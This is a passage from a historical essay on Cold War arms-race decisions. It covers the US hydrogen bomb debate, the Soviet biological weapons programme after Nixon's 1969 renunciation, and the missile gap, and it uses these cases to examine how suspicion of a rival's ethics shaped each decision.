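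Henry Smyth, a physicist who sided with the majority, wrote that a decision to hold back is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The simple game leaves this out. Gordon Dean, on the other side, objected that publicly renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, which is the fear of being outpaced. But even Dean and Strauss wanted to first approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to go ahead with the bomb only if that failed or could not be done soon.

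Sixteen days later, Strauss no longer advised approaching Moscow. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, listed numbered premises, and the third is the frankest use of suspicion about Soviet ethics in the dispute: "A government of atheists is not likely to be dissuaded" from building the weapon on moral grounds. He supported this with George Washington's remark that morality cannot survive without religion. This is again the fear of being outpaced, but here the rival gains its lead because the other side refuses on moral grounds to build the weapon, rather than because it stops for a safety test. Strauss then turned to the fear of the rival's victory. He wrote that if the United States alone gave up the bomb, the Soviet Union could very easily become its only owner, and he saw no satisfaction in that.

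He also did not think that the Kremlin would believe an American renunciation, an argument that fits none of the three fears. If he was right, suspicion was mutual, and a promise that the next president could withdraw was too weak to overcome it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) relied most on the fear of a Soviet victory. Their memorandum of 23 November began from the judgment that Soviet possession of the weapon without American possession "would be intolerable". They added that an American decision not to build it would not prevent others from doing so. They mentioned moral objections only to say that the military considerations "decisively outweigh" them. They made no claim about Soviet morals, because their argument required only that the Soviets might be able to build the bomb.

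Edward Teller, the physicist most devoted to the Super, had reached a similar view long before the Soviet test. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that nobody could prevent the bomb if it was possible, and that restraint could only delay it by some years. In 1949 he lobbied for it in Washington. The following winter, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed that he had spied for the Soviet Union, and Teller argued that Fuchs's information might have given Soviet designers a head start. That argument was about Soviet knowledge, so it would have applied equally to a rival with high moral standards.

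Fear of cheating had already limited which proposals reached the President. Moscow had rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. According to Bundy, Oppenheimer warned the diplomat George Kennan that any less binding plan would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. The Fermi–Rabi pledge was less binding, and the officials who prepared the papers for Truman's advisers never studied it. Yet Strauss in particular had reason to take it seriously, since he had pushed for the long-range detection system that picked up the Soviet test of August 1949, as Holloway recounts in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996).

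### Truman decides

Truman had asked three men for a joint recommendation: David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, who opposed the bomb; Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, who wanted it; and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, who was undecided. According to Oxford University Press's blog, Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' paper directly to Truman, bypassing the other two. By 19 January Truman had decided the paper made good sense. Acheson had meanwhile talked to Oppenheimer and Conant and could not understand why they thought the Russians might copy American restraint. His own advisers all assumed the Russians were already working on the bomb.

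The three men's meeting with Truman on 31 January 1950 lasted seven minutes. In the account that Bundy quotes, which probably came from Acheson, the President asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), he told the Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out programme. Fuchs's confession had come too late to affect the January decision, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) holds that it definitely influenced the March order.

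Truman asked only whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb. He assumed that it would if it could and, like the British railway planners of 1903, did not consider the case in which neither side built. Suspicion of Soviet ethics therefore mattered less as an argument than as an assumption that nobody in the room thought worth debating. Bundy writes that after the Berlin blockade and years of failed negotiation, American leaders took Soviet duplicity for granted.

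Domestic politics also pushed Truman to hurry. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, hinted that Congress would react badly if Truman did not approve a crash programme, and Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could begin. These pressures would have existed even if Truman had had a better opinion of Stalin.

### Would Stalin have held back?

Bundy thought that Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, because no president could have survived politically if the United States had renounced the bomb and the Soviet Union had then tested one. But he complained that Truman never heard a third option, which was to propose a ban on thermonuclear tests large enough to send debris into the international atmosphere. Such a ban would have built on the Fermi–Rabi annex and let both countries continue theoretical work. Bundy pointed out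 that the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests had lasted almost twenty years without inspectors by the time he was writing. He objected that nobody had asked Stalin, though he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted.

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the first Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought American restraint would have been useless. EncycloSearch quotes his judgment that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, as "a clever feint" or as stupidity. Either way, they would have avoided the trap and exploited the foolishness. Sakharov had no wish to flatter Stalin, and his judgment matches what the deterrence model predicts.

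David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, also doubts that a change in American policy would have brought a matching change in Soviet policy. Amok Dispatch, summarising his book *Stalin and the Bomb*, attributes this to what he calls Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality". For example, according to a 1995 review of the book in The New York Review of Books, Stalin strongly suspected that the American proposal for international control of atomic energy was a scheme to make the American monopoly permanent.

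Both judgments weigh heavily against the unconditional renunciation that Oppenheimer and Conant wanted, but they apply less directly to the pledge, because Sakharov was describing how Stalin would have responded to a unilateral concession. Under a test ban, the United States would have held back only as long as its instruments detected no Soviet explosion. A Soviet leader who suspected a trap could therefore have agreed and lost little, and one who meant to exploit the ban would have had to test, which would have exposed him.

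The ban had a weakness, because a government that trusted its designers' calculations might have stored untested hydrogen bombs, though it would have been taking a risk on a wholly new kind of device. In 1953 Soviet designers finished developing an ordinary atomic bomb of several hundred kilotons and never tested it. Their first thermonuclear device, tested that August, yielded about 400 kilotons, at the top of the range they had predicted.

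### What the Soviet archives show

Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began well before Truman's decision. Goncharov, who had worked at the main Soviet weapons institute since the 1950s, described its origins in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996). He used documents from the Russian Presidential Archive, which is closed to foreign scholars. He dates the first Soviet memorandum on the idea to September 1945 and the first team of theorists to June 1946. The Soviet government ordered research on a hydrogen bomb on 10 June 1948, and by that autumn Sakharov had thought of the layered design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. The Americans who said that the Soviet Union would build the bomb anyway were therefore right that it had already started work.

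They were right but did not know it. Holloway reports that the United States had no information about the Soviet thermonuclear programme until the test of August 1953. They also did not know that reports from spies in the United States had first aroused Soviet interest in the weapon. In March 1948 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of an American design, and a translation reached Stalin the next month. Soviet leaders took it as evidence that the Americans might be about to make major advances, and the order of 10 June followed. But the United States had no crash programme in 1948, and the design did not work. The spiral model fits this case better than the deterrence model, since fear of a rival's progress, much of it mistaken, prompted the Soviet programme.

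Truman's announcement seems to have speeded up the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. A conference in June 1949 had recommended how to organise the next stage, but Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet atomic project, made no new administrative decisions about it until 31 January 1950, the day of the announcement. Within four days the committee in charge met to discuss the hydrogen bomb, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. On 26 February the Soviet government ordered a one-megaton weapon, with a full-scale version due in 1954.

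The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Truman's decision caused the order. Soviet laboratories had been busy with their first atomic bomb until August 1949 and would have had people to spare afterwards, and the weapons institute was already recruiting theorists for the hydrogen bomb in December. An earlier *Research note* in *International Security* found that Soviet writers did not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus, and suggested that internal pressures mattered more. Goncharov's documents are better evidence than what Soviet writers chose to publish, and they support the conclusion that the American decision probably hurried a Soviet programme that had already begun.

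Asking Stalin first would probably not have left the United States as helpless as Strauss feared. He believed that if the country had waited for a Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up. The physicist Herbert York compared the tests that each country carried out and concluded that it would have had plenty of time, with a far larger stock of atomic bombs to protect it in the meantime. The dates support his conclusion. The first full-scale American thermonuclear explosion, known as Mike, came on 1 November 1952, thirty-three months after Truman's announcement. Had the United States waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then needed just as long, it would have reached the same point in about May 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb of comparable design in November 1955. A gap of half a year would have been alarming, but the Soviet bomb would probably have come later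 without American tests to learn from.

### The price of hurrying

When Truman gave his order, nobody knew how to build the weapon. Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* describes it as an idea without an implementation. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952 that the theoretical work of 1950 had shown that every important point of the American programme was wrong. In the spring of 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam finally found a workable design, which used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate charge of thermonuclear fuel.

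Soviet designers pursued the same unworkable approach for longer than the Americans. They spent years on a device like the one Fuchs had described and abandoned it only around the end of 1953. A government decree then committed them to an enlarged version of Sakharov's layered bomb, which was also unsuccessful. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded the Castle Bravo device in the Pacific. According to Goncharov, reports of its power convinced Soviet scientists that an effective design existed and that it could not be either of the two they had tried. By the end of April they had found the principle of radiation compression for themselves.

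The scientists who signed the majority annex in 1949 had foreseen something like this when they wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that the bomb was feasible. Bravo was only part of what pushed Soviet theorists towards a two-stage bomb. They had been looking for one since 1952, and in January 1954 Sakharov and a colleague had sketched one with the wrong mechanism for compressing the fuel. They would very likely have succeeded eventually, but the American programme, begun to keep the Soviet Union from being first, helped it to follow quickly.

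Both governments also knew from the beginning that fallout was a danger. In November 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that perhaps ten Supers might pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent, and Strauss replied two weeks later that new studies put the number at many hundreds. Soviet designers expected the test of August 1953 to spread fallout over a wide area, but the authorities evacuated a large number of people from the area only at the last minute. For the test of the two-stage bomb in November 1955, the designers replaced part of the fuel with inert material to protect the population, which cut the yield by about half. This shows that a state can reject a rival's moral objection to a weapon and still accept limits on how it tests that weapon. It does not refute Strauss's premise about atheists, because a government that limits the danger to its own people may still be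 willing to use the weapon on others.

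## Soviet biological weapons after the American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its biological weapons programme, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Within about two years the Soviet leadership had approved a huge secret expansion of its own programme. KGB officers told its scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons too.

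### What Nixon gave up

Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, published the declassified papers behind the decision. The administration wanted to answer public criticism, which had grown during the Vietnam War. The biologist Matthew Meselson gave Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser and his former Harvard colleague, studies arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and had limited military use. In his order, Nixon renounced all biological weapons, limited future research to defence, and told the Secretary of Defense to recommend how to dispose of the stocks, which included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. In February 1970 he also renounced toxins, which are poisons that living things produce.

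American and foreign reporters watched the disposal of the American biological weapons, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The army's laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland became cancer research laboratories.

The order allowed work on offensive techniques where defenders needed it, which a foreign observer would struggle to tell from a weapons programme. The CIA also broke the order by keeping a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, as congressional hearings revealed in 1975. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. They cannot explain the decision to expand it, which came years earlier, but they may have helped its supporters later.

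Nixon's decision was also a weaker signal of restraint than it looked, because the United States gave up weapons that its own advisers thought were of limited use and kept its nuclear weapons.

### A treaty without inspectors

Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told the US Congress how the Biological Weapons Convention came about. Negotiators had dealt with biological and chemical weapons together until Britain proposed a separate ban on biological ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final text, removing the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. Governments signed the Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological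 weapons.

The lack of inspections suited a government that meant to cheat, while one that greatly feared American cheating should have wanted inspectors in American laboratories. But the United States accepted the same text, so the omission alone is weak evidence of what either side intended.

The Soviet Union had already decided to break the Biological Weapons Convention when it signed it. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971. Zilinskas, working without the Soviet documents, which are still secret, puts the decision between 1969 and 1971.

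The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. The new programme set out to use genetic engineering, which Western scientists were then inventing, to make germs deadlier, hardier or harder to treat than natural ones. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which looked like part of the civilian biotechnology industry but reported to the 15th Directorate of the Soviet General Staff. Together with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, it ran 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight plants were ready for wartime use and together could have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

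*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Soviet scientists altered plague bacteria so that standard medical tests missed an infection until the disease had progressed. By 1990 they had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, although the stockpile still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, a former Biopreparat manager who moved to the West, describes his country stockpiling anthrax, plague and smallpox after it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

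### What Soviet officials believed

The evidence that Soviet officials disbelieved Nixon varies in quality. In August 1972 Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, led a team of four officials around the former American germ laboratories, and afterwards complained of the visit's "superficiality". CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes the Soviet visitors as "dismissive, disdainful" (CISSM 2013). Their reaction is poor evidence of sincere doubt. Conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, so they saw the laboratories much as the army had left them. Their government had also decided months earlier to expand its own programme, and had little reason to let them say they were convinced.

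Leitenberg and Zilinskas obtained more direct testimony from about a dozen former weapons scientists, whom they interviewed for their 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. All those who had worked in secret laboratories had been required to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotic duty, but others may have believed it.

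None of these scientists knew what the country's leaders thought. Zilinskas writes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, reached its decisions. The scientists' testimony shows only what the state told its staff. Leitenberg reports that from 1949 the Soviet state accused the United States of using germ weapons around the world, and that it fabricated every accusation. According to CISSM, Central Committee papers from the spring of 1953 describe the charges about the Korean War as fraudulent. A KGB briefing on American germs is therefore weak evidence of what the KGB itself believed.

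Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from raw reports that the American programme had ended, but may not have passed this on. He infers this because military intelligence often gave the General Staff inflated figures for American strength, which the generals used to win money from the Politburo. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American programme could have been operating between 1971 and 1992.

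Those who believed the American programme had continued held that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. This was false but had some basis, since before 1969 the programme had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 firms. A tour of Fort Detrick could not disprove it, and governments face the same difficulty in verifying commitments on military AI.

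The best evidence of sincere Soviet fear comes from before the renunciation. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, described a top secret Soviet decree of 17 August 1967 that reviewed evidence of an extensive and successful American chemical and biological programme and called for matching preparations. Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, could not obtain the decree and traced it only through an index to closed files. But the United States did have such a programme in 1967, so Moscow was responding to something real, much as the spiral model would predict.

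After 1969 the Soviet Union had less reason to fear American biological weapons. In November 1970 *Military Review*, a US Army journal, ran an article about engineered agents that would harm only some ethnic groups. An American reader could take it as one doctor's speculation, but in the Soviet Union such an article in a military journal almost always signalled official approval, so Soviet officers may have read it as a statement of American plans. Zilinskas is sure the article reached the general in charge of the Soviet programme, though he cites no document showing that it did.

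### The American deception

While Nixon was publicly declaring the American biological weapons programme over, other Americans were secretly telling Moscow that it continued. Accounts of this deception often focus on SHOCKER, an operation that ran for 23 years, according to Penguin Random House's *Cassidy's Run* (2000). In 1959 the FBI arranged for Sergeant Joseph Cassidy to catch the attention of a Soviet naval attaché and become a double agent. He dealt mostly with nerve gas, passing on false information meant to convince Soviet officers that the United States had a large chemical weapons programme and to lead their chemists into fruitless research.

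Leitenberg reports that from 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a deception about both chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 it included messages, sent through a double agent, claiming that the United States was continuing a covert offensive biological programme. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the Americans. The rest of the government did not know about the deception, and the National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971. The messages stopped by the middle of that year, some months before the date Leitenberg gives for the Soviet expansion.

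It is well established that the Americans sent the messages, but their effect is conjecture. In the subtitle of his article, Garthoff asks whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". In *Cold War Stories*, Ramsay quotes a newsletter report that Garthoff told a conference at Princeton that the Cassidy operation may have spurred the Soviet Union to make more lethal chemical and biological agents. According to the 2012 history, Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they falsely believed that the Americans were doing so. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of that history by the Federation of American Scientists, adds that the book calls the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held.

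Two years later Leitenberg came more firmly to the opposite conclusion, that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former members of the Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior weapons scientists. He also noted that the Central Committee papers he had obtained never mention the deception, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about what officials read in 1971. His interviews are stronger evidence, though people who served a government that broke a treaty may not remember its reasons accurately.

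The deception was probably not the main cause, because the Soviet programme had strong backers with their own reasons for supporting it. But it must have made the renunciation harder to believe for anyone who received the messages. An intelligence officer is likely to trust a secret source over a president's public speech, even when, as in this case, the source is lying and the president is mostly telling the truth.

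### Scientists, generals and military advantage

In Zilinskas's account, two men did most to create the new programme, and neither needed to believe that the Americans were cheating. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo on science. Soviet biology was far behind the West's. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Soviet leaders to suppress genetics from the 1930s until 1964, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up and, Zilinskas concludes, decided that the quickest way to get it was to promise weapons. A former weapons scientist remembered him saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal, but almost all the scientists he interviewed named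 Ovchinnikov as the person who had done most to win the leadership's support.

The other was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military's biological work since the 1950s. The Biopreparat scientist Igor Domaradskij recalled that in the late 1960s Smirnov's programme was so unproductive that the military command considered closing it, and some officers saw no need for germs when the country had nuclear weapons. Nixon's decision may have strengthened the case of these officers, who already doubted the weapons, since the Americans had apparently reached the same conclusion.

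Zilinskas thinks Smirnov answered the argument by insisting that the Americans had lied and hidden their programme. Officers who doubted this could hardly have refuted it. No record of the discussion is available, so this is a reconstruction, but it fits what is known of both men. If it is right, suspicion of American ethics helped win an argument inside the Soviet government, whether or not the people who voiced it were sincere. Officials who want a programme for other reasons have a strong incentive to believe the worst of a rival, or at least to repeat it.

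The weapons also had military uses that had little to do with American biological weapons. Soviet planners expected their country to be worse off than the United States after a nuclear war, and an epidemic among American survivors might have reduced that disadvantage. China was another likely target. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and a significant share of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed said the weapons were for use against China's much larger population. The delivery systems support their account. The Soviet military had sprayers for medium bombers and air-dropped bomblets, and Leitenberg notes that neither could reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. Europe, NATO bases and China were within range.

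A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, so the programme made sense only if Soviet leaders saw some value in using it or in being ready to. In 1971 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get credit and technology, while continuing massive military programmes so that they could pursue a more aggressive policy in the 1980s. He was answering colleagues who disliked his improved relations with Washington, so he may have exaggerated. If he meant it, he fits the deterrence model well.

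The available evidence does not show which motive mattered most. After a decade of research, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that they could not definitively say why the Soviet Union had pursued the weapons or whom it meant to use them on.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

The programme's known victims were Soviet citizens. In the spring of 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* puts the deaths at between 66 and 300, while Bangor Daily News reports at least 68. The authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat, since admitting the real source would have meant admitting that they had broken the treaty. They soon closed the plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

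The Sverdlovsk plant was reckless by standards that Soviet officials had already applied. In 1937 a scientist at a germ warfare institute outside Moscow unknowingly caught plague, travelled into the capital and infected two other people, and all three died. The Kremlin decided that the institute was a danger to Moscow and moved it to an island in a lake. After the Second World War the military nevertheless put its anthrax plant inside a large city. In the early 1970s smallpox also escaped from an open-air test in the Aral Sea and killed people in a port on the shore. None of the evidence suggests that fear of the United States made the Sverdlovsk plant careless. It had been operating in some form since 1949, 20 years before the American renunciation.

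The Soviet Union denied having a biological weapons programme for more than a decade. Soviet papers posted by the National Security Archive, an American research institute, show that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov joined discussions about hiding it in the late 1980s. Western governments learned of its scale only when the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain in 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

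In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the new president of Russia, publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the treaty. Russia also agreed that year to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but by 1996 the talks on access had collapsed. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia's official position became that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research.

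### American errors about Soviet weapons

American officials, meanwhile, probably overestimated the Soviet Union's willingness to use chemical weapons first. In the late 1970s Defense Secretary Harold Brown expected it to use them in a war even if NATO did not. Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist, said after the Cold War that the Soviet military regarded chemical weapons as secondary and planned to use them only in retaliation. He had an interest in saying so, but Zilinskas also judges that they had a minor place in Soviet doctrine. The Soviet military had encouraged the American fear by exaggerating its own abilities. Each government had therefore made itself seem more dangerous by deceiving the other, and each then faced a more frightened opponent.

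The "yellow rain" affair was a more public mistake. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its allies in Laos and Cambodia, where refugees described a yellow substance that fell from the sky and made people ill. Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen and concluded that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which defecate in flight in swarms. Other laboratories mostly failed to find the toxins that American officials had reported. Some analysts still defend the accusation, but the bee explanation accounts for the physical evidence much better.

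Such cases are difficult to judge even in good faith. *Medical Aspects of Biological Warfare*, a US Army textbook, lists obstacles including the lack of reliable medical data and the use of false allegations as propaganda. The United States was right that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, but it risked its credibility by making a charge that was probably false. FAS describes American intelligence on the real programme as meagre in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s. General distrust of Moscow did not help American analysts work out where to look.

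### Restraint that did not reassure

The spiral model predicts that restraint will calm a frightened rival, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme after the American renunciation. Defenders of the model can reply that the signal was poor, because Nixon gave up little of military value, the treaty had no inspectors and American agents secretly contradicted him. They can also cite the 1967 decree, which was a response to an actual American programme. But the argument about the poor signal holds only if the Soviet leaders who made the decision sincerely doubted Nixon, and the people known to have heard that he was lying were mostly their subordinates. American openness may even have helped the Soviet programme, since one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design.

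The deterrence model predicts that an aggressor will exploit restraint, and the Soviet Union did exploit the treaty. Other parts of the model fit badly. Soviet leaders did not follow Nixon's concession with demands based on their germ weapons, which they could not mention, and they told their own scientists that the United States was as aggressive as ever. It is also unclear whether firmness would have worked. The United States had kept a large programme until 1969, and the Soviet government had responded with an order to match it. Glaser's mixed type, a state that is both greedy and insecure, fits better. In 1971 the Soviet General Staff believed that it was behind the United States in strategic weapons and faced a hostile China, and Brezhnev apparently hoped to gain the advantage later.

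Nixon's choice was reasonable even against a rival that was likely to cheat. In terms of the earlier game, the United States lost little by holding back alone, because it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons and Soviet germ weapons could not reach most of its territory. Its European allies were more exposed because Soviet bombers could reach them. They were also poorly prepared for an attack, particularly on their crops and livestock.

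Inspections might have helped those allies more than an American germ arsenal would have, but the Soviet programme was spread among dozens of sites, many of them disguised as civilian research facilities. Until the 1989 defection, Western governments would not have known which sites to inspect.

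## The missile gap and the dispute over action and reaction

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have several times as many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) as the United States. In fact the United States pulled ahead. Satellite photographs eventually proved this, because missile bases are much easier to find than germ laboratories disguised as civilian factories. American officials also suspected the Soviet Union of ruthless aims, which the photographs could not check.

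### From bombers to missiles

The missile forecasts grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers, which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, and in 1956 the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers in four or five years. CIA economists then studied photographs of the Bisons' tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24 but none ending in 15 to 19, so the factory was probably building in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed.

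The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. The United States then planned to have 65 Atlas ICBMs by 1961. According to Kaplan, nobody had solid evidence for the figure of 500, which the Air Force had in effect carried over from an earlier estimate of Soviet bombers.

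Analysts had arrived at the number by assuming that Moscow's main goal was to be able to attack many targets in the United States, which American targeting studies suggested would take about 500 bombers. When the bombers did not appear, the analysts kept the assumption and looked for another weapon that would fit it.

Suspicion of Soviet aims also explains much of the disagreement in the U.S. intelligence community's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). Its analysts calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 to be very sure of crippling American nuclear bomber bases. They saw no sign of the crash programme this would require, so they forecast 140 to 200 by then. The Air Force's intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and that cost would not stop them. He forecast 640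 for mid-1963, while the majority expected 350 to 450.

Six months later the agencies' estimates were further apart. They admitted in the U.S. intelligence community's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they could not positively identify any operational launch site, and that they had derived their figures partly from their view of Soviet strategic thinking. For mid-1963 the Army and Navy expected about 200 launchers, the Director of Central Intelligence 400 and the Air Force 700. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to overestimates.

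The table sets the forecasts of February 1960 beside the estimate of September 1961 and the number of launchers that CIA analysts later established.

| | Majority forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | | 38 |
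| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

### Who gained from the high figures

A high estimate of the Soviet missile force justified a large American one, and with it a bigger share of the defence budget for the Air Force. The Army and Navy competed for the same money, so they had as much reason to prefer low estimates. Their estimates were closer to the truth, but still more than double the actual number for mid-1963.

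Companies and politicians had a stake too. In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington was a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, had an interagency committee check the claim. The committee found no support for it and guessed that Lanphier's Air Force sources were counting tests of shorter-range missiles. Symington still told President Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him.

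Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the missile gap, since an aide had shown him how the belief in a bomber gap arose. But he would not tell Symington about the U-2 spy planes that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, so the people alleging a missile gap lacked that evidence. Secrecy also limited what analysts knew at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. From 1959 they received estimates only from the Air Force and did not know that other agencies had lower ones. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, published an influential article in January 1959 on how easily a surprise attack might destroy America's bombers. He said that comparing missile numbers was beside the point, but Kaplan argues that he relied on the Air Force's pessimistic estimates.

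Nikita Khrushchev also benefited for a while. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts believed this. His boasts made the Soviet Union look formidable at little cost, but they also helped Americans who wanted more missiles.

None of this proves that the Air Force was lying. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, says in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that its officers had misread very limited information and were not trying to mislead anybody. The CIA, which had no bomber force to fund, had also endorsed the figure of 500 in 1957.

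### Proving that something is not there

By 1960 analysts had plenty of evidence of Soviet missile tests but none of missile bases. They estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, which would be hard to hide. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, replied that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. To rule this out, American analysts needed photographs of almost everywhere a missile could be.

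The U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union by 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot one down and the flights ended. In August the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few missiles. His report alone did not settle the question, but by the summer satellite photographs had shown that many suspected missile sites were empty or still under construction.

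*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the U.S. intelligence community completed on 21 September, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. The Air Force dissented again and estimated about 50.

The agencies also explained the low number. The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but cumbersome, and around 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. American planners had imagined the Soviet military racing ahead. The Soviet decision had nothing to do with moral scruples, but it shows that a rival can be hostile, secretive and boastful without rushing to deploy a weapon.

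### Why the United States kept building

The United States kept building strategic weapons after the gap disappeared. After Sputnik it had started or speeded up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By September 1967, according to *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), it had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers in underground silos, 656 missile launchers on Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

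One reason was that the September 1961 estimate was reassuring only about the present. Its analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. Another was McNamara's attitude to risk. In December 1962 he advised President Kennedy to "buy twice what any reasonable person would say is required", saying that the country could not risk having too few. In terms of the earlier game, satellites had lowered the estimated chance that the rival was rushing, but McNamara thought being caught short would be so damaging that even a small chance justified building more.

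Domestic pressure also mattered. In *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), Michael Krepon lists the demands of the armed services, which McNamara could not restrain, among the things that wore him down. This pressure would have existed whatever the satellites found.

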